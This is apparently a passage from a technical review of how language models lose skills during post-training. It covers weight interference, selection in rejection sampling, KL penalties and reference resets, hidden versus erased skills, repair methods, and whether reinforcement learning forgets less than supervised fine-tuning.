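When few training prompts ask for verse, or the score barely depends on rhyme, a model loses little reward by rhyming badly, which explains why a loss of that skill persists. The loss may start because training changes weights that the skill also depends on, or because the selection of training answers leaves fewer examples of the skill for the next round.

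### Shared weights

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. Let L_old be the loss on an older skill, for instance on a set of well-rhymed poems. Training on something else moves the weights by a small step d, a list with one entry for each weight. A standard approximation, the second-order Taylor expansion, gives the effect on the old skill:

change in L_old ≈ g_old·d + ½ d′Hd

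Here g_old is the gradient of the old loss, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. The product g_old·d multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, or the curvature of the loss. The prime turns d from a column into a row, so d′Hd is a single number, which grows with the square of the step's length.

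The new training does not optimise L_old. It takes the step d = −η·g_new, where g_new is the gradient of the new loss and η is the learning rate. To first order, this step changes L_old by −η(g_old·g_new), where g_old is the gradient of L_old. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and L_old rises.

A model with two weights illustrates the possible cases. Suppose g_old is (2, 0), η is 0.1, and the old loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 10 along the second.

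| New gradient | Step d | g_old·d | ½ d′Hd | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (−2, 0), opposed | (0.2, 0) | +0.40 | +0.02 | +0.42 |
| (2, 0), aligned | (−0.2, 0) | −0.40 | +0.02 | −0.38 |
| (0, 2), orthogonal | (0, −0.2) | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The aligned case is backward transfer. In the orthogonal case the gradients are at right angles and the first term vanishes, but the old loss still rises because it curves steeply upwards in the direction of the step. (A later section on safety returns to near-orthogonal gradients, in successive DPO stages.)

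Curvature matters most for a skill the model has just finished learning. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) points out that the gradient of the old loss is then close to zero, which leaves only the second term. That term is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of d, the change in weights. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies this limit to language models. The limit implies that forgetting should be small when the old loss is flat or the weights move little.

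The limit describes the worst direction, though, and the actual damage depends on the direction in which the new task changes the weights. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) found that forgetting varied considerably with the choice of second task when the first was held constant. The approximation also holds only for small changes to the weights. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) restricts it to a single optimiser step or a brief adaptation, but a full round can take thousands of steps, and g_old and H change as training proceeds. The formula explains how forgetting can arise but can't predict how large it will be after a full round.

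*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the damage to the output embeddings, the weights that set each token's score as a candidate for the next word. Each training example raises the score of the correct token and slightly lowers all the others, so a token that never appears in the new data receives only small downward pushes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size, which can turn small but steady pushes into full-sized steps. A constant in the divisor, ε, damps this effect. Raising ε for these weights alone removed 39.4 to 67.9 per cent of the forgetting across seven stable settings, without using old data or impairing the new learning. The experiments involved a change of subject matter, not training on a reward, but a round with few poems might affect rare poetic words in a similar way.

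Training on a reward can weaken performance even on tasks the reward measures. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a rule-based reward and sorted the problems into five groups by the model's initial accuracy. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest group and fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four. All five groups still finished above their starting accuracy.

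### Selection of training answers

The second route runs through the data. The numbers in the following example are invented to show the mechanism.

Suppose a model rhymes on 80 per cent of poem prompts, so the odds of a rhymed answer are 4 to 1. Developers then run several rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning with a reward that slightly favours something else, perhaps natural word order, which is easier to achieve without rhyme. If selection halves the odds of a rhymed answer in every round, and each new model rhymes as often as the answers it trained on, the odds fall to 2 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 2 over three rounds, and the share of rhymed poems falls to 67, 50 and 33 per cent.

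A slight preference for unrhymed poems can halve the odds of rhyme because selection keeps only the highest scores. Suppose the scores of rhymed and unrhymed poems are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and unrhymed poems average 0.3 points more. If selection keeps only poems at least 2 points above the rhymed average, it keeps about 2.3 per cent of the rhymed poems and 4.5 per cent of the unrhymed ones, which roughly halves the odds. If it kept every poem above the rhymed average, it would keep 50 and 62 per cent, and the odds would fall by only about a fifth.

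Stricter selection also moves real models further from the reference model. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that, in repeated DPO training on mathematics, the KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.0031 with 2 sampled answers per prompt to 0.0071 with 16, with diminishing gains in accuracy. The paper attributes this to answers that reach the correct result through false reasoning, which are more likely to appear in larger samples. A reward that checks only the result scores these answers as highly as sound ones, so the quality of the reasoning can decline without being measured.

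This mechanism could have affected Llama 2-Chat even if Meta started every version from the same model, because it does not require one version to inherit another's weights.

If the reward does not depend on rhyme, selection leaves the expected share of rhymed answers unchanged, and the actual share drifts only because the samples are small. Suppose a model rhymes on 10 per cent of poem prompts. If the training set contains ten such prompts, with one answer each, the chance that none of the answers rhymes is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, usually between 80 and 120 answers would rhyme. Drift can raise the share as easily as lower it. But once none of the answers in the training data rhyme, later rounds have no examples to copy, and the model can rhyme only if it still draws on what it learned in pretraining.

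In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this neutral case, but with personality traits instead of skills. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. In each later cycle, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on answers the previous cycle's model gave to requests for advice, without selecting among them. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, a mystical, effusive tone stayed at about the same strength, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles.

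Small samples gave erratic results. Superstitious optimism grew stronger when the researchers used 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 initial examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers also repeated one of the runs in which it had grown, changing only the random seeds of the later cycles, and none of the ten repeats reproduced the growth. If a single series of models loses a rare behaviour, the loss may therefore have happened by chance.

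### Too little capacity, or steps that are too large?

Changing shared weights need not damage an old skill if the model has enough capacity to store both it and the new one. Marek and colleagues, whose findings on model size and pretraining length appeared in the previous section, designed their experiments to separate the effects of limited capacity from those of optimisation, the way training changes the weights.

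Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the pretraining data. They cite earlier research that puts a transformer's storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model of this size can hold at most about 3 megabytes. A model with spare capacity should be able to learn Spanish and keep its old predictions, but in a model with none, a stronger penalty can only protect English at the expense of Spanish.

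In one experiment, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, or about 100 billion tokens in all, could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. Adjusting the strength of the penalty changed only the balance between the two.

In a broader test, the researchers trained each model until it reached a target loss on Spanish or had made 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but the small or heavily pretrained ones never reached the target. Limited capacity thus explains the forgetting that remains when training explicitly protects the old skill, but not why models with spare capacity also forgot badly under a weak penalty.

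To test the effect of optimisation, Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, 3.2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They then fine-tuned the models at different rates until all had the same loss on Spanish. The models forgot least when the learning rate was high in pretraining and low in fine-tuning. Both results fit the loss expansion because, according to earlier work that the researchers cite, high rates in pretraining lead to flatter regions of the loss, where H is small, and low rates in fine-tuning make each step d shorter.

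Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning helped only up to a point. Beyond that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without improving the final model. Training fewer weights did not prevent forgetting either. When a 205-million-weight model moved from general web text to mathematics, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding old data to the training was far more effective, as a later section describes.

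Most of these models had 46 million weights or fewer, and they learned one new task from ordinary text, not from a reward. The experiments don't show that any large assistant has lost a skill because it lacked capacity. A regression like Llama 2-Chat's, which went away after the training data changed, gives little reason to suspect a lack of capacity.

### What a KL penalty protects

Developers can also discourage change directly, with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained to judge, which is the purpose given in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). It also penalises every change in the answers to the training prompts, including changes in qualities that the reward does not measure.

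For the rhyming example, a formula that Ackermann and colleagues use for the ideal result of such training reduces to:

new odds = reference odds × e^(Δ/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty and Δ is the reward for a rhymed answer minus the reward for an unrhymed one, assuming that all answers of each kind score the same. If Δ is zero, the odds of a rhymed answer are the same as in the reference model. If Δ is −0.69β, the odds halve, so when β is 0.1, a disadvantage of 0.07 points halves them. Real training may not reach these odds, partly because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

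With a fixed reference, further rounds on the same reward leave the odds at 2 to 1, because the penalty still refers to the original 4 to 1. If developers replace the reference with the newest model after every round, the odds halve each time:

| Round | Rhymed, fixed reference | Rhymed, replaced reference | KL from latest reference | KL from original model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
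| 2 | 67% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0.06 | 0.51 |

The last two columns apply to the replaced reference and count only whether a poem rhymes. Each round looks like a small change, but after three rounds the model's distance from the original is about nine times the distance it moves in any one round. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, k rounds with a replaced reference and a penalty of strength β give the same result as a single penalty of strength β/k against the original model. Changes from Meta's early rounds of rejection sampling, which had no KL penalty, could compound in the same way, since each round drew its candidates from the newest version.

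Even a fixed reference protects rare skills poorly, because the penalty depends on the divergence averaged over all training prompts. If poems make up 1 per cent of those prompts and nothing else changes, the divergence of 0.51 adds only 0.005 to the average.

The compounding can continue beyond a few rounds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated preference training with a method closely related to DPO. It proves that if developers fully replace the reference model each round and people's preferences rank the answers consistently, the model eventually gives all its probability to the top-ranked answer. If preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the probabilities can rise and fall indefinitely.

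Keeping part of the original model in the reference limits the loss. Chen and colleagues blend the original and newest models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. In the rhyming example, the share could fall no lower than 50 per cent with an equal blend, or about 0.4 per cent with nine parts of the newest model to one of the original. The researchers saw the same pattern when they simulated their equations on 4,924 sets of preferences built from human ratings, but they did not train a language model.

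Roe and colleagues trained models with DPO over repeated cycles, using each cycle's starting checkpoint as the reference. Each cycle trained the model to favour the newest model's answers over the initial model's. When every cycle continued from the last checkpoint, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone often grew stronger from one cycle to the next. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly prevented this. Restarting changed both the initial weights and the reference, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. In one run where a trait grew, sentences also became much shorter, although coherence scores from GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers, fell only slightly.

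Developers replace the reference because a fixed one can stop learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs, resets the reference because the accumulated penalty outweighs the reward after a few hundred steps. The reset lets the model improve again. Resets can also raise quality. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight model to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time with resets and 62.2 per cent without. Weakening the penalty against the original model did not achieve the same gain, so the equivalence with β/k does not fully describe real training. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to resets steering the model towards flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. Resets made almost no difference on a larger model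 from another family.

Those scores measure only summaries, so they don't show whether the models lost other skills. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that replacing the reference makes it less effective at preserving the base model's capabilities. If the reference is meant to preserve them, the guide recommends keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

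## Is a lost skill erased or only harder to elicit?

Harmon and colleagues caution that some of the forgetting they measured may mean only that the knowledge had become harder to elicit. A model that stops rhyming may no longer know which words sound alike, or it may still know and write unrhymed verse anyway. A test with fixed prompts gives the same score in both cases, but the two explanations predict different results when someone tries to get the skill back:

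| Attempt | If the skill is erased | If it is only harder to elicit |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | No prompt restores it | Some prompts do, such as one with worked examples |
| Retrain on the skill | Learning is as slow as in a model that never had it | A few examples are enough, and the skill also returns on material they do not cover |
| Repair the weights | The repair has to bring the skill in from outside, through old data or old weights | Undoing a small part of the change is enough |

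A skill can also be partly erased and partly hidden, so the three attempts may not agree.

### Answering the wrong task

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) proposed an early explanation of hidden skills. A prompt rarely specifies its task completely, so the model has to infer it. Fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the new data, but the model may still be able to do the older task. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost capability.

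Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a formula that expresses a similar idea:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) · P(answer | prompt, task)

The sum runs over all the tasks the prompt might be setting. Suppose a model treats 90 per cent of poem requests as requests for rhymed verse, succeeds in 80 per cent of those cases, and never rhymes otherwise. It rhymes 72 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning cuts the 90 per cent to 20, the model rhymes only 16 per cent of the time, although it is as good at rhyming as before. Asking explicitly for rhyming couplets might restore the rate. If fine-tuning had instead lowered the 80 per cent success rate, a clearer request would not help.

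Tang, Hua and colleagues also report an example that looks like mistaken inference. They fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. One then replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. The share of non-food queries that the models recognised as non-food fell from 98.8 per cent before fine-tuning to 22.6 per cent afterwards.

Prompting can show that a seemingly lost skill is still there, but it can't show that the skill was erased, because a prompt nobody has tried might still elicit it.

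### Hidden first, eroded later

Relearning speed can be measured without finding a prompt that elicits the skill. In one experiment in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning made a model much worse at predicting stories with a feature labelled "Twist". When the researchers trained it on such stories again, it needed fewer examples than a control model and reached a lower loss.

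Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model one set of facts about invented people and then a second set. Accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent within 150 steps of training on the second. Retraining on half of the first set restored accuracy to nearly 100 per cent when done at that point, and to 96 per cent when done after the second task was complete. Facts about one invented person cannot be inferred from facts about another, so retraining could restore the omitted facts only if the model had kept them. The researchers measured the drop on the first token of each answer and the recovery on the whole answer, a stricter test.

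Palit and colleagues saw a model recall old facts again without retraining on them. They pretrained the model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then trained it only on new people whose answers resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. The facts that came back must therefore have survived the collapse.

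Palit and colleagues used a simplified model to help explain this. The internal vector for each fact has one part that all facts share and another that is specific to that fact. If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, training moves the shared part towards that half. Answers in the other half then rank lower overall, but their order relative to one another hardly changes. At the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for most facts in group A. The network also rescales every vector to a fixed length, so a large shared part makes the fact-specific part small. Eventually this interferes with the new facts too, and training shrinks the shared part, which makes the old facts accessible again. Small changes to the fact-specific parts accumulate throughout and cause the slow decline at the end. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary,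 the researchers saw only the slow decline.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar sequence with an artificial grammar. They pretrained models on strings from the grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing strings with the dropped rules, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret those rules in a given string and use them to predict what came next.

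The models stopped using a rule after a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, but lost the ability to interpret it after a number inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by ten would therefore make them take ten times as many steps to stop using the rule and a hundred times as many to lose the ability to interpret it. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar separation between the two losses.

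These controlled experiments used facts and grammar and did not test a large assistant trained on a reward. Still, they suggest that the same skill can be harder to elicit early in a training round and partly erased by the end of a long round.

### Problems that earlier checkpoints solved

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for losses within a single training run. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 problems, using reinforcement learning in one set of runs and SFT in another, and saved eight checkpoints per run. They use the term temporal forgetting for questions that an earlier checkpoint answered correctly and the final one got wrong. Depending on the model and the test, these made up 6.4 to 56.1 per cent of all questions. (The paper's abstract calls these figures shares of the final errors, but its definition and results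 use all questions.)

The researchers always took the most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling but not lucky guesses. The highest figures come from GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. If a model guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints, the share of questions it got right at least once and then wrong at the end would be:

0.75 × (1 − 0.75^7) ≈ 0.65

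Guessing alone could therefore produce 65 per cent, more than any figure in the study. The model with the 56.1 per cent result finished with an accuracy of 25.3 per cent, about the level expected from guessing. The MATH-500 results, which range from 6.4 to 29.8 per cent, are better evidence because models must work out an answer instead of choosing one.

Li and colleagues then spread their attempts at each problem across the eight checkpoints, a method they call Temporal Sampling. With 64 attempts per problem, this method solved over 19 percentage points more of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition than the final checkpoint alone. The gains were over 13 points on AMC, another mathematics competition, and 4 on the 2025 AIME. Both methods had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts do not explain the gains. As another control, the researchers took the most common answer across three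 unrelated models. Three checkpoints from the same run beat this mixture by 4 to 9 points.

The paper does not report what share of the lost performance the additional solutions recover. These solutions also come from earlier weights, so they do not show that the final model could still find them. Answers to many questions switched between right and wrong several times during training, which looks more like instability than steady erasure.

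### Repairs after training

Three methods from 2026 recover general skills after fine-tuning. All of them use the model from before fine-tuning in some way, so a high recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean that the fine-tuned model still had the skill.

SFT-as-context relies on the parent most directly. The child answers the query, and the parent then writes the final response using the query, the child's answer and an instruction to treat that answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. Tang, Hua and colleagues tested the method on 19 pairs of models, using 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, nutrition and general skills. Fine-tuning had lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points, and the method recovered 94.2 per cent of that loss while keeping 92.0 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning.

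The controls on the nutrition task show that the recovered general skill came from the parent and that the child had not regained it. When the child received its own answer and the same instructions, it recognised only 17.9 per cent of non-food queries, even fewer than before. When the parent received its own answer, it kept its general skills but still estimated nutrition about as badly as before. A second pass therefore cannot explain the result.

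In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair the weights directly, without data or further training. For each table of weights, they subtract the parent model's values from the child's to get the change that fine-tuning made. They then use singular value decomposition to break this change into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. They assume that useful learning produces a few strong patterns and random training noise produces many weak ones, so they discard every pattern below a threshold and add the rest back to the parent's weights. For a square table, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength. In one layer of a Llama model, they kept 30 of 3,072 patterns.

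Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three points and 55 had risen by at least three. On average, the repair recovered 80.9 per cent of each fall and kept 73.1 per cent of each incidental rise, while accuracy on the new task stayed at 97.3 per cent of the fine-tuned level. In the worst case, training on medical questions had reduced a Qwen model's GSM8K score from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent. The repair recovered 87.6 per cent of that loss, raising the score to roughly 82 per cent.

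For comparison, the researchers took a weighted average of the parent's and child's weights. This repaired almost as much of the damage, 76.3 per cent, but kept only 55.8 per cent of the incidental gains. Most of the repair therefore does not depend on separating signal from noise, although the separation helps preserve fine-tuning's incidental gains.

Neither method shows that the skill survived in the child, because restoring all of the parent's weights would repair all of the damage even if the child had lost the skill completely. The experiment does show that most of the damage was unnecessary, since the models could keep nearly all of the new skill without it.

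*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and adds a small side network. The side network reads the model's internal states and corrects the final one before the model chooses a token. A gate applies the correction to general prompts and mostly withholds it on prompts from the new domain. The researchers trained a side network for each of nine fine-tuned models, then trained another network, called a hypernetwork, to generate a side network for a model fine-tuned on a domain not used in that training. The hypernetwork's input is a summary of how the fine-tuned model's internal states differ from its parent's on 150 general prompts.

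The repaired models reached 93.4 per cent of their parents' average general score and kept 99.5 per cent of their performance in the new domain. The first figure makes the repair look more effective than it was, because the unrepaired models already reached about 85 per cent of the parent's score on Qwen2.5-7B and 79 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. The published scores imply that the repair recovered about 77 per cent of the lost points for Qwen and 50 per cent for Llama.

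Repairing a fine-tuned model with a small side network gives better evidence that some of the earlier skill survived, because the corrected answers still depend on the model's own processing. One Qwen model scored zero on the MATH benchmark after training to sort voice-assistant requests into seven kinds. Adding a side network with about 10 million weights raised its score to 35.8 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for the original model. A network that small could hardly solve such problems by itself.

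The researchers trained the side networks and the hypernetwork on labelled examples from the training portions of the same 15 benchmarks they used to measure recovery. Some repaired models scored well above their parents. One parent scored 51.4, its child 59.9 and the repaired child 70.4, so part of the improvement was new learning. The full method recovered about 7 points on average, and giving every Qwen model the same side network lowered the average score by only 2.24 points, so most of the repair was not specific to what a particular model had lost.

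### What the difference means for a user

Most users cannot retrain a model or access its weights or an earlier checkpoint. When an ordinary prompt fails, they get the same bad answer whether the skill is hidden or gone. Rewording the request could help only if the skill is hidden, but even a clear request may not be enough. Tang, Hua and colleagues gave the nutrition models meal descriptions in other languages and explicitly asked them to answer in the language of the description. The parent models did so 77.3 per cent of the time, and the fine-tuned models 1.9 per cent.

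A hidden skill is easier for a developer to restore than an erased one. If some wording reliably brings the skill back, the developer can add it to the system prompt so that users don't have to find it themselves. A short round of training on a few old examples may also be enough. If the skill is gone, the developer has to teach it again or return to an earlier checkpoint, and users may have to wait for the next version.

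## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that when reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reach the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning has lost less of what the model could do before. They also claim that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much is forgotten. The "razor" is reinforcement learning's tendency to find, among the many ways of solving a new task, one close to what the model already does.

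Harmon and colleagues compared released models and found similar forgetting after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Those models also differed in their training data, so controlled experiments are a better test.

### The evidence for RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For the language models they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they used no KL penalty. In mathematics and chemistry, they trained the SFT models on correct answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including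 MMLU and tests of coding and instruction following.

A model can learn more of a new task by forgetting more of its old skills, so comparing one run of each method would prove little. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the most each method retained at each level of new-task performance. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved more of the old skills at moderate new-task accuracy, but they declined quickly as it approached its best results.

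The researchers needed many more runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so each digit image had several correct answers, as a written question often does. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

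A curve based on KL(starting model‖trained model) accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. Measures of how much the weights or internal activations had changed accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71 per cent, a weaker fit that the researchers attributed to noise in their estimates.

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a set of correct digit labels that stayed as close as possible to the classifier's original predictions. SFT on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence, at least in the small network, that the distance from the original predictions matters more than the algorithm. They say they have no mechanism to explain why moving further on one task should damage another.

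### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly 60 per cent of the time, correctly by method B 30 per cent of the time, and correctly by method C 10 per cent of the time. If developers sample its answers and keep only the correct ones, 75 per cent of those use B and 25 per cent use C. A model that matches this mix is always right and uses B three times as often as C, just as the original did. Its KL divergence from the original, KL(new‖old), is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, which is the lowest possible value for a model that is always right.

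Now suppose the training answers come from an expert who always uses C. A model that copies the expert perfectly is also always right, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. It has had to give up B, even though B was also right.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches whichever correct solution has the lowest KL(new‖old). Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee this result for them. The proof also concerns KL(new‖old), whereas KL(old‖new) best predicted forgetting, though both predicted it well in the classifier.

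*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a related problem in a simple linear model. Even when every demonstration is correct, SFT also fits the demonstrator's style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. In this model, reinforcement learning avoids the problem if training starts with no preference between styles and follows the exact gradient.

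In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) use a simulation to show that reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT depends on the starting policy. They modelled the policy as a probability curve with one or two peaks, and the target as an old peak to keep plus a new one to learn. With two peaks, the reinforcement learning objective moved one to the new target and left the other largely intact, while the SFT objective took some probability away from the old peak. With only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. Reinforcement learning also began to forget in the two-peak case when the new target was far from anything the policy already did.

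### Own answers or the algorithm?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in more than the source of its answers. It also learns from wrong answers, by making them less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Model's own current answers | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
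| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which amounts to sampling from the current model and fine-tuning on the correct answers, retained old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, resembled SFT in how much it retained, so retention depended on using on-policy data.

Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained on MMLU, Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) or IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions that a program can check. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. These results count against the explanation in *Reinforcement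 Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) that models resist forgetting because the size of each update depends on how informative the reward is.

The answers also have to be recent. Chen, Razin and colleagues found severe forgetting when they fine-tuned models on correct answers sampled once, before training began. When they instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

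KL predicted forgetting less well in their results. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27 per cent of the variation. GRPO moved the 1-billion-weight Llama model further on Countdown (a KL of 70.6) than SFT moved it on MMLU (48.4), yet the model lost nothing on other tasks after the GRPO run and 28.9 points after the SFT run. KL values from different tasks may not be comparable, but the prediction also failed within MMLU. Training on the model's own initial answers gave a lower KL than training on a larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but caused more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9).

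KL does separate GRPO from the SFT variants on every task in these experiments. It is much less reliable for ranking two SFT runs.

### SFT with gentler settings

Chen, Razin and colleagues report very large losses from SFT. Training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5, whereas GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that such losses come mostly from the training settings. They reran four of these comparisons, then repeated the SFT runs with a learning rate five to ten times lower and batches of 16 or 32 examples instead of 128. Each cell below gives the change in points on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks.

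| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Gentler SFT settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases (an 8B and a 1B model, each trained on MMLU and IFEval). They also improved learning on MMLU, but on IFEval they reduced the new-task gain by 4.4 points in the 8B model and 1.6 points in the 1B model. In the 8B model, SFT with these settings roughly matched GRPO on MMLU but learned less than GRPO on IFEval. The 1B model still forgot more with SFT than with GRPO on both tasks, though it also learned more on IFEval.

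The original learning rate is uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* gives 0.000005 for its 8B model, but Joshi and colleagues used 0.00005, following the released training script. Their rerun came close to the published losses, which suggests the script is right. They also ran GRPO with only one configuration per setting, so tuning may have improved its results too.

Chen, Razin and colleagues tried a lower learning rate on models trained on their own initial answers. It reduced forgetting, but the models did not reach the same new-task performance even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that a third pass did not make up for a low rate. Smaller batches may explain why their runs still learned well, because using 16 examples per batch instead of 128 gives the model eight times as many updates in each pass.

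They left out Countdown because its SFT answers contained no written reasoning. The missing reasoning may also explain some of the damage in the original study, where SFT on Countdown reduced Llama 3.1 8B's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation from 41.6 per cent to zero. Training on answers without reasoning had a similar effect on mathematics in TRACE.

### What tuning costs

The main experiments in *Tune for Retention* compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), not with reinforcement learning. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, given the correct demonstration, scores each token. SDFT is on-policy but needs no reward, so it can learn from the same demonstrations as SFT. A later section covers on-policy distillation from separate teachers.

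Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with seven learning rates and three batch sizes, making 21 combinations for SFT and twice as many for SDFT, which has one more setting. They tested nine kinds of older skill and chose the combination with the highest sum of new-task gain and average change in old skills. They also looked for the largest gain available if the old skills could fall by no more than a fixed amount. The first two columns of figures give the gain and the loss under the first rule, in points:

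| New task | SFT, gain / loss | SDFT, gain / loss | SFT gain, loss of 3 at most | SDFT gain, loss of 3 at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
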